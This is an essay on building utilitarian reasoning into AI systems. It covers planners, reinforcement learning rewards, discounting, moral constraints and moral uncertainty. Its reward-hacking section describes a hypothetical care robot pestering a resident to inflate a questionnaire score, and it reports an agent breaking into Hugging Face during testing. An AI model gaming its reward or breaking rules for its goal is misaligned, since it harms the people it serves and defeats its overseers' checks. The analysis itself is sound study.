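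J. J. C. Smart favoured a traditional reply, that the effects of an act die away like ripples on a pond. This is plausible for many effects, but a change in who exists does not fade, because those people have descendants.

A better reply appeals to expected utility. If an unforeseeable catastrophe is just as likely to follow from phoning the old man's daughter as from not phoning her, the two possibilities cancel out and the choice depends on the foreseeable effects. Lenman doubts that ignorance justifies treating the chances as equal, and the cancellation has to be very exact. Suppose that action A is 10 units better than B in the short run, and that each has an even chance of a long-run effect of +1,000,000 or −1,000,000. A's expected utility is then 10 units higher. But if A's chance of the good long-run effect falls from 50 to 49.9995 per cent, its advantage disappears.

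Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), accepts the reply that distant effects cancel out when there is no reason to expect them to favour either action. She thinks the reply fails when there are substantial reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Saving children's lives, for instance, may change the size of a population, which could have good or bad effects on wages, politics and the environment. A care robot deciding whether to make a telephone call faces the first kind of ignorance, while a program that divides an aid budget between countries faces the second. Ending the program's calculation after ten years does not make the later effects cancel out.

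Another reply is that every plausible moral theory faces this problem, because each gives consequences some weight. The problem is worse for utilitarians, though, because a theory that includes other duties can still provide a reason to keep a promise when the long-run effects are unknown.

### Horizon, pruning, sampling and stopping

In practice a designer has to decide how far ahead the machine looks, which possibilities it ignores and how long it calculates. Each decision can change what the machine does.

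Too short a horizon leaves out later losses. Suppose Hal's planner subtracts 2 units for stealing the insulin. With a one-hour horizon, it scores taking the insulin at −7 and waiting at −6, so Hal waits. With a two-hour horizon, it scores taking the insulin immediately at −7, waiting throughout at −8.4, and waiting then taking it at −8.8, so Hal takes it immediately. If the planner always uses a one-hour horizon, Hal will wait twice and end up following the policy scored at −8.4.

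A planner that looks only one step ahead can also underestimate a risk. In the expanded version of the dilemma, the delivery is 200 minutes away, the model moves in ten-minute steps, and Carla has a 10 per cent chance of dying at each step without her insulin. The planner would calculate her risk as 10 per cent, but if she goes without insulin for all 20 steps, it is 88 per cent.

Changing the length of a time step requires changing the probabilities too. The expanded version keeps Hal's 0.6 chance of dying but applies it to every ten minutes instead of every hour, which makes the emergency far deadlier than in the original. An hourly risk of 0.6 corresponds to about 0.14 every ten minutes. At 0.6 every ten minutes, his chance of surviving 200 minutes without insulin is about one in 91 million.

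Scaling down later rewards, instead of cutting them off at a fixed horizon, can also make an agent neglect later harms. If a care robot multiplies the weight of a reward by 0.9 for each ten-minute step, then at midnight it gives a harm to its patient at 8:20 the next morning, 50 steps later, about half a per cent of its full weight.

Pruning means dropping plans without working them out in full, which is safe if the planner can prove that they will not turn out best. Waiting an hour already gives Hal an expected utility of −6, and nothing later in the model can raise the total, so a planner that has scored taking at −5 can drop every plan that begins with waiting. Pruning on a guess is riskier. Suppose a resident asleep in a chair has a 0.3 chance of later getting up alone in the dark and falling, which has a utility of −10. Waking him and helping him to bed has a utility of −1 but removes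 the danger. Leaving him scores −3 and waking him −1, yet a planner that drops any plan whose first step makes things worse will leave him in the chair. Lindner and colleagues judge plans as wholes because an early loss may be necessary for a later gain.

Pruning may also save less computation than a designer hopes. Kolker and colleagues used a planner that explores only the parts of the problem that look promising on at least one moral consideration, but it still had to examine 243 of the 286 combinations.

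Sampling replaces the full calculation with an average over simulated futures, and it typically errs by missing rare disasters. If an action has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a loss of 10,000, its expected loss is 10. A planner that simulates 100 futures has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no disaster. It then estimates the loss at zero and ranks this action above a safe one with a loss of 5. If one disaster does appear, the estimate rises to 100. The designer can calculate the expected loss from known disasters separately and use sampling for the rest. A planner that samples many options also tends to choose one whose estimate is too favourable, so it should test its choice again on fresh samples.

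For tasks with no fixed end, planners usually repeat the Bellman calculation until the values hardly change. If each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 1 per cent, stopping when no value changes by more than 0.1 in one repetition can leave some values wrong by as much as 9.9, because the small changes from further repetitions would have added up.

In an emergency, delay counts as an action. If Hal's planner needs an hour to conclude that he should take the insulin, he ends up with the policy worth −8 instead of the one worth −5. If the risk is spread evenly over the hour, ten minutes of calculation lowers the expected value by about 0.7 units, so it is worthwhile only if it is likely to improve the choice by more than that. Estimating the likely improvement also takes time, so a fixed deadline is often more practical. Stenseke suggests keeping exhaustive calculation for problems with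 plenty of time, such as planning how to distribute supplies. For emergencies, a designer can compute the policy in advance and have the machine look up the answer, provided that she foresaw the situation. If she did not, the machine needs a default action in case it has no plan by the deadline. Doing nothing is the worst of the three policies for Hal, even though it may look cautious.

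## Training a utilitarian objective into learning systems

Hal's planner could work backwards because someone had specified the probability of each death. For many tasks nobody can supply such a model, so a designer lets the machine learn from experience. It acts, receives a reward, and gradually learns to favour actions that bring higher rewards. The machine may never use a utility function when it chooses. The designer builds a moral standard into the rewards during training, but the machine may not learn what the designer meant by them.

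### How reward shapes behaviour

In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, the machine keeps an estimate of each action's value and corrects it after every trial:

new estimate = old estimate + step size × (reward − old estimate)

If the step size is 0.1 and the estimate starts at 0, a reward of 5 raises it to 0.5, and another reward of 5 raises it to 0.95. Over many trials the estimate settles near the action's average reward. The machine usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another, since otherwise it might never find a better one. If actions have delayed effects, the correction also includes the estimated value of the next state, as in the Bellman equation, but the machine uses the outcomes it experiences instead of known probabilities.

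A machine that learns by trial and error can hurt people while it learns. A care robot, for example, cannot be left to ignore real falls so that it learns how harmful this is, so designers train such machines in simulation first. The machine then also learns any mistakes in the simulation.

A language model's actions are its answers. One common training method samples several answers to the same question, scores them, and adjusts the model to make answers that score above the group's average more likely. Because the adjustments are spread over billions of numbers, a designer cannot tell what objective the model has learned just by reading them.

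The prisoner's dilemma shows how much a learning agent's behaviour depends on its reward. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

| Reward and action | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff: cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Own payoff: defect | **5** | **1** |
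| Sum of both payoffs: cooperate | **6** | **5** |
| Sum of both payoffs: defect | 5 | 2 |

A learner rewarded with its own payoff does better by defecting, whatever the other player does. If the same learning algorithm is rewarded with the sum of both players' payoffs, it always does better by cooperating.

### Is reward maximisation utilitarian?

In *Expected Utilitarianism*, Heather Roff argues that reinforcement learning and utilitarianism are deeply similar. Bentham's agent learns what is good through pleasure and pain, and a learning machine learns it through a reward, none of which is a moral idea in itself. In both cases, the value of a choice is a prediction of how much of the signal will follow. Some utilitarians start from the equal importance of everyone's interests and treat maximising the total good as a by-product of respecting it. Roff argues that in a reinforcement learner,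 maximising the total is itself the goal.

Roff cites a historical link in answer to the possible objection that "utility" in mathematics and "utility" in ethics merely share a name. Richard Bellman's methods drew on John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility, whose notion of utility goes back to Bentham. But this shared history does not guarantee that the two terms mean the same thing. Two selfish learners in the prisoner's dilemma use Bellman's mathematics correctly and end up with 1 each when they could have had 3 each, which no utilitarian would recommend.

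Roff's own account contains the main reason for doubt. Utilitarians rely on sympathy and moral education to widen a person's concern from their own pleasure to everyone's. A reinforcement learner, as she says, is not social to begin with and has only its reward, so it is closer to an egoist than to a utilitarian until a designer puts other people's welfare into the reward.

Her argument does establish the weaker claim that anyone who trains a machine this way has accepted that every consideration must be combined into one number and that a higher number is always better. A right can be included only as a penalty, and a large enough reward will outweigh any finite penalty.

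Adding a second person's payoff may still leave out most of the people affected. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make. The table uses the paper's demand formula to add the customers' surplus, which is how much more the products are worth to customers than they pay.

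| Price charged by both firms | Combined profit | Customers' surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (cost) | 0 | 117.6 | **117.6** |
| 1.47 (competition) | 44.6 | 71.5 | 116.1 |
| 1.93 (monopoly) | **67.5** | 32.7 | 100.2 |

A reward equal to the sum of both firms' profits favours the monopoly price. The same rule produced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but here it would train the firms to act as a cartel, because customers are not players and the sum leaves out their welfare. Adding their welfare to the reward favours selling each unit for what it costs to produce, provided that a given sum of money matters equally to everyone and the firms have no other costs to cover.

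### Moral rewards for language models

Lu and colleagues build on 2024 work by Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, who fine-tuned language-model agents (trained existing models further) on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Tennant and colleagues wrote values explicitly into the reward, whereas training on human ratings leaves the values behind the ratings implicit. Their utilitarian reward was based on consequences, and their deontological reward on the agent's actions.

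These two kinds of reward can lead to different behaviour. Suppose a rule-based reward subtracts 3 for defecting against someone who cooperated in the last round and is otherwise 0. It gives the agent no reason to cooperate with a persistent defector. The summed reward does, because the pair gets 5 if the agent cooperates and 2 if it retaliates. If the agent cooperated for 100 rounds, the defector would collect 500 and the agent nothing. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) notes in its review of earlier research that moral constraints can encourage cooperation but may also leave models open to exploitation by selfish agents.

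A strict utilitarian does not mind who gets the 500, but she would still object if a single act of retaliation could make the other player cooperate from then on. Retaliating lowers the pair's total by 3 in that round and raises it by 1 in each later round, so it produces a net gain if more than three rounds follow. A learner can discover this only if its training partners respond to how it treats them.

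Lu and colleagues teach by example instead of by reward. They took GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and produced two versions of it, each fine-tuned on 400 solved games. In these games the second player sees the first player's move. Every solution works through the payoffs and ends with the strategy that maximises a stated utility function. For the self-interested version, utility is the agent's own expected payoff. For the moral version it is

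U = (1 − κ) × own expected payoff + κ × own payoff if the other player used the same strategy

with κ set at 0.5. The second term asks what would happen if everyone acted this way, so the function is Kantian, not utilitarian. With the payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, the difference shows when the other player has already defected. A utilitarian still cooperates, for a total of 5 instead of 2. A Kantian agent whose strategy is to cooperate first and return cooperation can defect here, because if everyone used its strategy nobody would defect first and the retaliation would never happen.

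The researchers ran each model through 50 sessions with six sets of payoffs and compared the results with those of 112 people in an earlier experiment.

| Share choosing to cooperate | Moving first | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 31% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 98% | 2% |
| Self-interested version | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Moral version | 98% | 89% | 6% |

A utilitarian player should sometimes defect. In one of the six games, two cooperators get 45 each, but if only one player cooperates, the defector gets 90 and the cooperator gets 10. Once the first player has cooperated, a utilitarian second player should therefore defect, because this raises the combined payoff from 90 to 100. In this position, GPT-4o cooperated 90 per cent of the time and the moral version 32 per cent. An assessor who treated cooperation as a measure of utilitarian behaviour would have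 wrongly rated GPT-4o as more utilitarian.

The self-interested version also departed from its utility function. In the same game, given its stated beliefs about the other player, cooperating first was worth 27.5 points and defecting about 50, yet it cooperated in every session. Lu and colleagues suspect that their training examples contained too many games in which cooperating first was the best move. The model seems to have learned the usual answer, whether or not it also learned the reasoning behind it.

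Transfer to other tasks was harder to interpret. In a dilemma where a self-driving car must kill either its passenger or ten pedestrians, both versions and the original GPT-4o always called saving the pedestrians the moral choice, so their answers did not distinguish them. When asked whether it would buy a car that maximises lives saved, the self-interested version gave an average score of 20 out of 100 for travelling with a family member and 87.5 for travelling with a coworker. The moral version gave about 66 and 67. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that the two had learned different preferences. But the buyer is also in the car in both scenarios, so an agent that cared only about itself should have given similar answers and preferred a car that protected its passengers. The self-interested version did neither, showing almost no interest in a car that protected its passengers.

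In the pricing game, both versions charged more than the competitive price under instructions that stressed long-run profit, though the moral version charged less than the self-interested one. Under instructions that encouraged undercutting, the moral version often charged slightly less than 1.47. Lu and colleagues suggest that moral preferences may make agents more competitive. Their utility function predicts the opposite, because half of it is the profit a firm would make if its rival charged the same price, and that profit is highest at 1.93. The lower prices were good for customers, but a designer could not count on the same result in another market, because the function does not explain them and there were only three runs for each pairing and set of instructions.

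The choice of training game may affect how well moral behaviour carries over to other settings. *Pedagogical Games* reports that fine-tuning a language model on purely numerical games, with moral rewards but no moral language, cut harmful actions by up to 35 per cent in unrelated interactive environments. This happened with repeated public goods games but not with two-player reciprocity games, and only when the difficulty of the environment suited the model's ability. In a public goods game, players pay into a pot that grows and is then divided equally. If four players share a pot that doubles, someone who pays in 10 loses 5 while the group gains 10. A model that has learned to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, which is a two-player game, may therefore not behave well elsewhere.

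*MoralReason* (2025) trains a model on written moral dilemmas, rewarding it for following a chosen moral theory. On dilemmas unlike those in training, the score for utilitarian alignment rose from 0.207 to 0.964. Training towards deontology raised the corresponding score from 0.207 to 0.657, and virtue ethics was harder still. Reinforcement learning can therefore make a model give utilitarian answers very consistently. However, the score measures agreement with a theory, so a model could score perfectly while badly misjudging which action would help people most.

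### A utilitarian assistant trained on written principles

*Utilitarian AI Alignment*, a small project from a course on AI safety, used five written principles in place of a numerical reward. The principles were to maximise net well-being, count everyone equally, ignore duties and rights unless they improve outcomes, use the best evidence, and state who gains and who loses. The project used the first stage of Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and rewrites answers according to such principles.

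The project collected 5,000 harmful requests and 3,000 ordinary ones. A small model that had not been trained to refuse requests answered them. A 70-billion-parameter model then criticised and revised each answer three times, using a different principle each time. The project trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the revised answers.

The new model mostly reasoned about consequences on 150 test prompts, and its author judged nearly all the answers acceptable to a good proportion of people. Some answers were poor. When asked whether it is moral to let a drug cartel operate if it funds orphanages, the model gave a circular answer about wanting to help both the children and the police. Another answer wrongly described "guilty until proven innocent" as a legal principle that protects defendants.

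The mild results provide little evidence about utilitarianism. The larger model had its own safety training, which the author acknowledges may have shaped the revisions. In one sample, it revised an answer about whether to live in a city or a suburb by adding a promise to ignore duties, traditions and rights, although none of these had come up. This suggests that some of the training taught the vocabulary of the principles more than how to apply them. The project also left out the reinforcement learning stage of Constitutional AI, so it did not test what happens when a model is trained to score as highly as possible on a utilitarian standard.

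### Discounting as a moral choice

Reinforcement learning usually shrinks later rewards. If γ is the discount factor, the learner maximises

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now and r₁ the reward one step later. With γ at 0.99, a harm 100 steps away has a weight of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent of a present one. The machine will therefore cause a harm of 2.7 at that distance to avoid a harm of 1 now.

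How far away the harm is in real time depends on the length of a step. If a step is a day, the harm is a little over three months away, but if it is a minute, the harm is less than two hours away. An engineer who shortens the step to make a robot move more smoothly, without changing the discount factor γ, also makes the robot give far less weight to later harm to its patient.

Discounting is mathematically useful because the total reward for a task with no end may otherwise be infinite. If γ is 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step for ever is worth exactly 100. This value of γ can also represent a 1 per cent chance at each step that the task will end and nothing more will happen. That assumption suits a game, but not the care of a patient who will still be in pain after the robot's shift ends. The designer can account for uncertainty about a future harm by giving it a probability, but also discounting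 the harm for that uncertainty would count it twice.

Any weight beyond that is a preference for the present. People may reasonably apply such a preference to their own pleasures, but a care robot applies it to other people, so someone counts for less because they will be hurt later. The discount factor can also change how the machine treats others. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, one act of retaliation lowers the learner's payoff by 3 now and may raise it by 1 in every later round. Those gains are worth γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 if γ is 0.99 and about 2.3 if it is 0.7. The learner would therefore retaliate if γ is 0.99 and tolerate exploitation indefinitely if it is 0.7.

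Replacing the discount with a fixed cut-off brings back the problem of short horizons. A language model rewarded for each answer separately is an extreme case, because what the user does after reading an answer affects the training only if the person or program scoring it predicts this and scores the answer accordingly.

### Reward hacking and Goodhart's law

Even a reward that includes everyone has to measure their welfare somehow. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, if a company rewarded its care robots according to a questionnaire that residents fill in each evening, the robots might learn to raise the scores without improving the residents' welfare.

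| Robot's behaviour | Resident's well-being | Questionnaire score |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves her alone | 4 | 4 |
| Keeps her company | 7 | 7 |
| Pesters her until she gives a high score | 3 | 9 |

The questionnaire is a perfect measure as long as the robot has discovered only the first two behaviours. Once it discovers pestering, the worst option earns the highest reward. This is reward hacking, where a high score no longer reflects what it was meant to measure. Further training makes it more likely because the robot has more chances to discover pestering.

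In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* cites the incident as an example of how advanced models can break rules or bypass safeguards while pursuing their assigned goals.

A score that counts only whether an agent reaches its goal ignores harm to others, so an agent that breaks into someone else's system on the way can score as well as one that keeps to the rules. An agent did this during testing, which shows that designers cannot assume a machine will respect limits that its goal leaves out. Because the break-in happened in testing rather than training, it does not show which training reward, if any, taught the agent to do it.

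Roff calls reward hacking an old utilitarian problem. Bentham thought the children's game of push-pin as good as poetry if it gave as much pleasure, and Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that would give anyone who plugged in the best possible feelings. Roff argues that an agent told only to maximise its pleasure would do so, just as some learning agents will tamper with their own inputs when they can. She adds that to blame a man who plays push-pin and neglects his children, we must appeal to some goal beyond his pleasure.

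For a utilitarian, though, the children's pleasure was always part of the goal. The man is a bad utilitarian because he counts only himself, and so is a machine that secures its own reward while the people in its care suffer. The comparison therefore works better against egoism. Pleasure also differs from a designer's reward, because a hedonist considers pleasure the good itself, so more of it cannot be a false reading, while the reward is only evidence of something else and can be faked.

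One of Roff's suggested remedies is satiation, a point at which the agent has had enough reward. If the company counted no questionnaire score above 7, the robot would gain nothing by pestering the resident instead of keeping her company. It would also lose nothing, so the cap removes the incentive to hack without creating one to care. Her other suggestion, several objectives at once, makes it harder to fake everything together but requires a way to settle conflicts between them. (Some researchers would have machines learn from reasons instead of rewards.)

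### What laboratories say their models should aim at

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec describing how it wants its models to behave. The version of 29 October 2026 has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, although two of the five values sound utilitarian. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), faithfulness means understanding what OpenAI, developers and users want, rather than obeying them literally. OpenAI sets the limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users guide the work within the bounds set by both.

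Unlike a utility function, which ranks outcomes, this ordering ranks sources of instructions. In the Spec's example of a user comparing job offers, the model may take account of the user's earlier remark that they like predictable hours, as long as it shows them this assumption and lets them correct it. A utilitarian adviser would also consider whether another applicant needed the job more.

OpenAI had already rejected the utilitarian alternative in March 2026. Its *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal, but not one for its models to pursue autonomously. The company says that if models obeyed or refused instructions according to OpenAI's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be deciding moral questions on a very broad scale. A utilitarian can accept this restriction as a decision procedure, because a model calculating everyone's good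 for itself might do more harm. OpenAI's reason is instead that it values people's autonomy and intellectual freedom.

thezvi notes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the October revision also lets users explicitly override the Spec's principle of controlling and communicating side effects, which was previously at the level only OpenAI controls. A utilitarian calculation gives a bystander's loss the same weight whether or not the user has authorised it. Other parts of the Spec still protect bystanders, including its fixed prohibitions, which the revision did not change.

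Anthropic trains its Claude models with a written constitution. thezvi describes OpenAI's principles as deontological and contrasts them with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. Neither approach amounts to maximising total utility. "Minimise harm" is one of five values that, thezvi notes, often conflict, and the published summaries give no weights for settling those conflicts. To turn it into a utility function, someone would have to specify a baseline for harm, which people count, a common scale and how to trade harm off against the other four values.

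Training with human feedback reintroduces numerical scores. People or other models compare answers, and a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer. The language model then learns to produce answers that score well. This has the form of the maximisation that Roff describes, but the score measures how well an answer meets someone's standards, not how much welfare it produces. The score is also subject to Goodhart's law, since an answer can be preferred without meeting the standard that the evaluators were asked to apply. According to CNA, OpenAI has admitted that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec and is exploring training methods to help them learn the Spec's principles.

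## Adding constraints, moral uncertainty and human correction

A mistake in the utility function can lead the machine to do something terrible, whether a designer computes the best action or trains a system to find it. The designer can guard against this by restricting what the machine may do, having it consult more than one moral theory, or letting people overrule it.

### Bans, strict rankings and penalties

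A designer can restrict the machine in three ways. She can forbid some actions before it compares utilities. She can rank avoiding harm strictly above benefit, so that benefit only breaks ties between equally safe actions. She can also subtract a finite penalty for harm. Suppose a care robot is choosing how a frail resident will spend the afternoon. The benefits below exclude the harm of a fall.

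| Option | Benefit | Chance of a serious fall | Benefit minus 100 × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in her chair | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Walk indoors | 10 | 0.1% | 9.9 |
| Walk in the garden | 14 | 3% | 11 |

If the robot may not choose any option with more than a 1 per cent chance of a fall, it picks the walk indoors. Under strict ranking, it keeps her in her chair. If a fall carries a penalty of 100, it takes her into the garden.

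Under strict ranking, the size of the benefit makes no difference. If sitting had a 0.1 per cent chance of a fall and walking indoors a 0.1001 per cent chance, the robot would still keep her in the chair because of the extra one-in-a-million risk. No robot can estimate risks that precisely, so errors in the estimates would often decide how she spent her day. The same happens in the insulin dilemma. When Kolker and colleagues ranked Carla's life above Hal's, Hal had to wait at home because taking Carla's insulin put her at some risk. When they ranked Hal's life first, any chance of saving him justified any risk to her.

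Treating small differences in risk as ties, an obvious repair, can produce a circular ranking. Suppose the robot ignores differences of less than 1 percentage point, and the risks are 0 per cent for the chair, 0.8 per cent for the indoor walk and 1.6 per cent for the garden. The indoor walk then beats the chair, the garden beats the indoor walk, and the chair beats the garden.

A finite penalty avoids both problems, but the machine will accept the harm if the benefit is large enough. In the table, the robot takes the resident into the garden if the penalty is below about 138, gives her the indoor walk if it is between 138 and 10,000, and keeps her in the chair if it is larger. If the benefit of the garden rose to 1,000, the robot would take her there unless the penalty were above about 33,300. *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through MORL* (2021) presents a way to design a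 learning environment so that an agent provably learns to behave ethically while pursuing its own objective. To guarantee this with a penalty, the designer needs to know the most that the agent could gain by misbehaving. If the gain is at most 50 and the misbehaviour has at least a 1 per cent chance of triggering the penalty, any penalty above 5,000 is enough.

A ban does not weigh harm against benefit, but the designer has to decide how likely a harm must be before the ban applies. In *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023) follow the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson in rejecting a ban on every action with any chance of breaking a rule, because it would be too restrictive. The usual alternative is a threshold, but if the threshold rises with the benefit at stake, the ban becomes an elaborate form of utilitarianism. A threshold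 for single actions also lets risks build up. A robot that took the resident on 100 walks, each with an independent 0.9 per cent chance of a fall, would never break the 1 per cent rule, but she would have about a 60 per cent chance of falling at least once.

### Deriving the bans from principles

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, propose two tests that an action, taken together with the reasons for it, must pass before its utility matters. The generalisation test requires that the reasons would still hold if everyone who had them acted the same way. Suppose an ambulance uses its siren on every trip to arrive sooner. If all ambulances did this, drivers might start to ignore sirens, and the reason would no longer hold. A survey of drivers can show whether they would, but the generalisation test makes the answer morally relevant. The autonomy test rules out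 actions that are incompatible with other people's ethical plans, unless those people have given informed consent. The machine then picks the action with the highest expected utility from those that pass both tests.

In their driving example, a pedestrian dashes in front of a car while another car follows close behind. Failing to brake would kill or seriously injure the pedestrian, so it is incompatible with her plans. Braking might cause a crash, but it might not, so it is compatible with the plans of the driver behind. The bans therefore permit only braking, and the machine chooses it without comparing utilities.

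Kim and colleagues say that braking passes the test even if it is unlikely to avoid a crash. The test would therefore require the car to brake even if braking had a 99 per cent chance of killing five people behind it. A test based only on whether an outcome is possible cannot distinguish a remote risk from a near certainty, and here it eliminates the safer option before the utility calculation, which could have corrected the mistake.

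### Planning within a moral constraint

Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, apply the constraint to a whole policy:

maximise V(π) subject to ρ(π)

V(π) measures how well policy π completes the task, and ρ(π) is true if the policy is morally acceptable. The planner's variables are the expected number of times the machine takes each action in each state, with later times discounted. To forbid a state, the planner sets this number to zero for every action that might lead there. A softer version assigns a penalty to each neglected duty and limits the expected total penalty over the whole policy. A third version permits only actions that a chosen moral exemplar has taken in the same state.

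They tested the method on a simulated car making three journeys. Task value depends on travel time, and the table shows how much of it the car lost compared with one under no moral constraint.

| Constraint | Journey 1 | Journey 2 | Journey 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never exceed the speed limit | 14.55% | 15.33% | 20.12% |
| Also slow down among many pedestrians | 21.13% | 22.35% | 27.92% |
| Duties, with a penalty limit of 3 | 16.07% | 16.52% | 24.30% |
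| Duties, with a penalty limit of 9 | 7.91% | 7.15% | 18.87% |
| Copy a cautious driver | 21.13% | 22.35% | 27.92% |
| Also avoid highways and crowded places | 40.89% | 94.43% | 30.28% |

The second and fifth rows are identical, although one represents obedience to commands and the other virtue. An assessor could not tell from these figures which theory the designer had in mind.

In a small user study, seven planning and robotics experts programmed a car to follow two rules. The car could drive fast in light pedestrian traffic, or at normal speed in heavy traffic, at most once per journey on average, and it could never drive fast in heavy traffic. When the experts wrote the rules as a constraint, every car took the best permitted route, and the task took them 24 minutes on average. When they adjusted the rewards instead, it took them 45 minutes, and most of the cars either broke the rules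 or drove more slowly than necessary.

All the cars with a constraint committed exactly one violation, the most the experts had allowed. A planner that gains by breaking a rule will break it as often as the limit permits. A designer who prefers no violations but can tolerate one should therefore not rely on "at most once" alone. She could add a small penalty for each violation within the limit.

Sometimes no policy satisfies the constraint, as when a car must have no chance of entering a forbidden state but every available action carries some chance of it. Svegliato and colleagues say that the developer should then reconsider the moral implications of the system and, if it is safe, change the model or the constraint. That is reasonable in the laboratory, but a car already on the road needs a fallback. It could minimise the expected number of violations and use travel time only to break ties,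 but this would be a strict ranking, with the drawbacks already described.

Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, extend the method to theories that require the machine to consider other people individually, including act utilitarianism. In their example, a car merging into another lane must minimise the total expected driving time of everyone involved. To check this, it needs a model of each driver's situation and of how its own movements would affect them. For some theories, the computation needed to build the constraint grows exponentially with the number of people. The design also reverses the usual arrangement by making total welfare the constraint and the car's own journey the objective. If the constraint requires the best possible total, the car can use its own goal only to choose between plans that achieve that total.

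### Learning reasons from feedback

A machine can also learn its constraints. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, describes an agent that delivers parcels across a narrow bridge. The agent might push people off by bumping into them, and anyone in the water will drown unless the agent rescues them.

At first the agent may ignore a drowning person because nobody has taught it that drowning matters. A "moral judge", such as a group of people with a stake in the system, then tells it that it had a reason to attempt a rescue. The agent adds a rule linking the fact that someone is in the water to an obligation to rescue them. It can also learn from such feedback that someone standing on the bridge is a reason not to push past. If it cannot meet both obligations, it learns from further feedback which has priority. One component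 then blocks forbidden moves, while a separately trained network carries out rescues. The agent pursues its delivery within these obligations.

In early experiments, a prototype learned its reasons from feedback and followed the obligations it inferred. An assessor can see which reason led to an action. This is much harder when a reward is spread across a neural network. The agent can also apply what it has learned to any situation with the same morally relevant facts.

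The weakness is that a priority between reasons ignores the size and probability of the consequences. Dargasz thinks an agent that gives rescue priority, and so pushes someone off the bridge to save a drowning person, is arguably reasoning soundly. With only these two rules, it would do the same if three people stood on the bridge, or if the person in the water had almost no chance of survival. Dargasz discusses this problem and suggests using expected outcomes to set priorities in future versions. This would bring back much of the calculation that the reasons were meant to replace.

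### Averaging over moral theories

Any constraint presupposes some view of what is wrong, and the designer may be unsure which view is correct. Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral theory or principle is correct, as distinct from uncertainty about facts. The best-known way to handle it treats theories much as expected utility treats outcomes. The designer gives each theory a credence, which is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and each theory scores every action for choiceworthiness, or how good the action is according to that theory. The machine then chooses the action with the highest expected choiceworthiness:

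EC(a) = Σ credence in theory × that theory's score for a

Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, apply this to a firefighting robot in a burning hospital. The left room contains scarce insulin that could save dozens of patients if a military blockade continues, and the right room contains an unconscious patient. The robot can deal with only one fire. It has a credence of 0.6 in a utilitarian theory that scores the left room 1 and the right room 0. It has a credence of 0.4 in a deontological theory, based on a rule about people in immediate danger, that scores the left room 0 and the right room 3.

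Szabo and Modgil argue that these credences should depend on the situation. A small robot cannot reliably predict how long a blockade will last, so they limit the utilitarian theory's weight for the left room to 0.1. They then rescale that room's two weights from 0.1 and 0.4 to 0.2 and 0.8, so that the weights add up to 1. The weights for the right room do not change.

left room: 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2

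right room: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.2

(The paper prints 0.9 instead of 0.8, but this doesn't change the result because the number is multiplied by zero.) The robot goes to the patient, but it would have done so even without the adjustment, since the left room would have scored only 0.6.

In their second example the adjustment does change the choice. Act utilitarianism again scores the rooms 1 and 0, while a two-level theory, which follows rules where it has them and calculates otherwise, scores them 4 and 3. Both theories prefer the left room. After the adjustment, the credences are 0.6 and 0.4 for the left room but about 0.13 and 0.87 for the right:

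left room: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2

right room: 0.13 × 0 + 0.87 × 3 = 2.61

The robot therefore chooses the room that ranks second under both theories. Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which women can have a higher admission rate in every department of a university but a lower rate overall. They consider the result acceptable, but it seems hard to justify. With any single pair of credences, the left room scores exactly 1 higher, because it scores 1 higher under each theory. The right room wins only because the robot, when scoring that room, gives more weight to the theory under which both rooms score higher. An unreliable forecast is a reason to change the probability that the blockade will continue. If a better probability made the right room preferable, the theories' own scores would reflect that.

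### When one theory decides everything

Expected choiceworthiness has a more general problem, which philosophers call fanaticism. A theory that uses very large numbers can control the decision even if its credence is very low. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with another fire scenario. One person has collapsed in the room on the right, and there is an even chance that four people are trapped in the room on the left. The utilitarian theory, with a credence of 0.99, scores the left room −1 and the right room −2. The deontological theory, with a credence of 0.01, scores the left room −10,000 and the right room −1,000.

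left room: 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × (−10,000) = −100.99

right room: 0.99 × (−2) + 0.01 × (−1,000) = −11.98

The robot goes to the right room, as the deontological theory recommends. It would do so as long as its credence in that theory was above 1 in 9,001.

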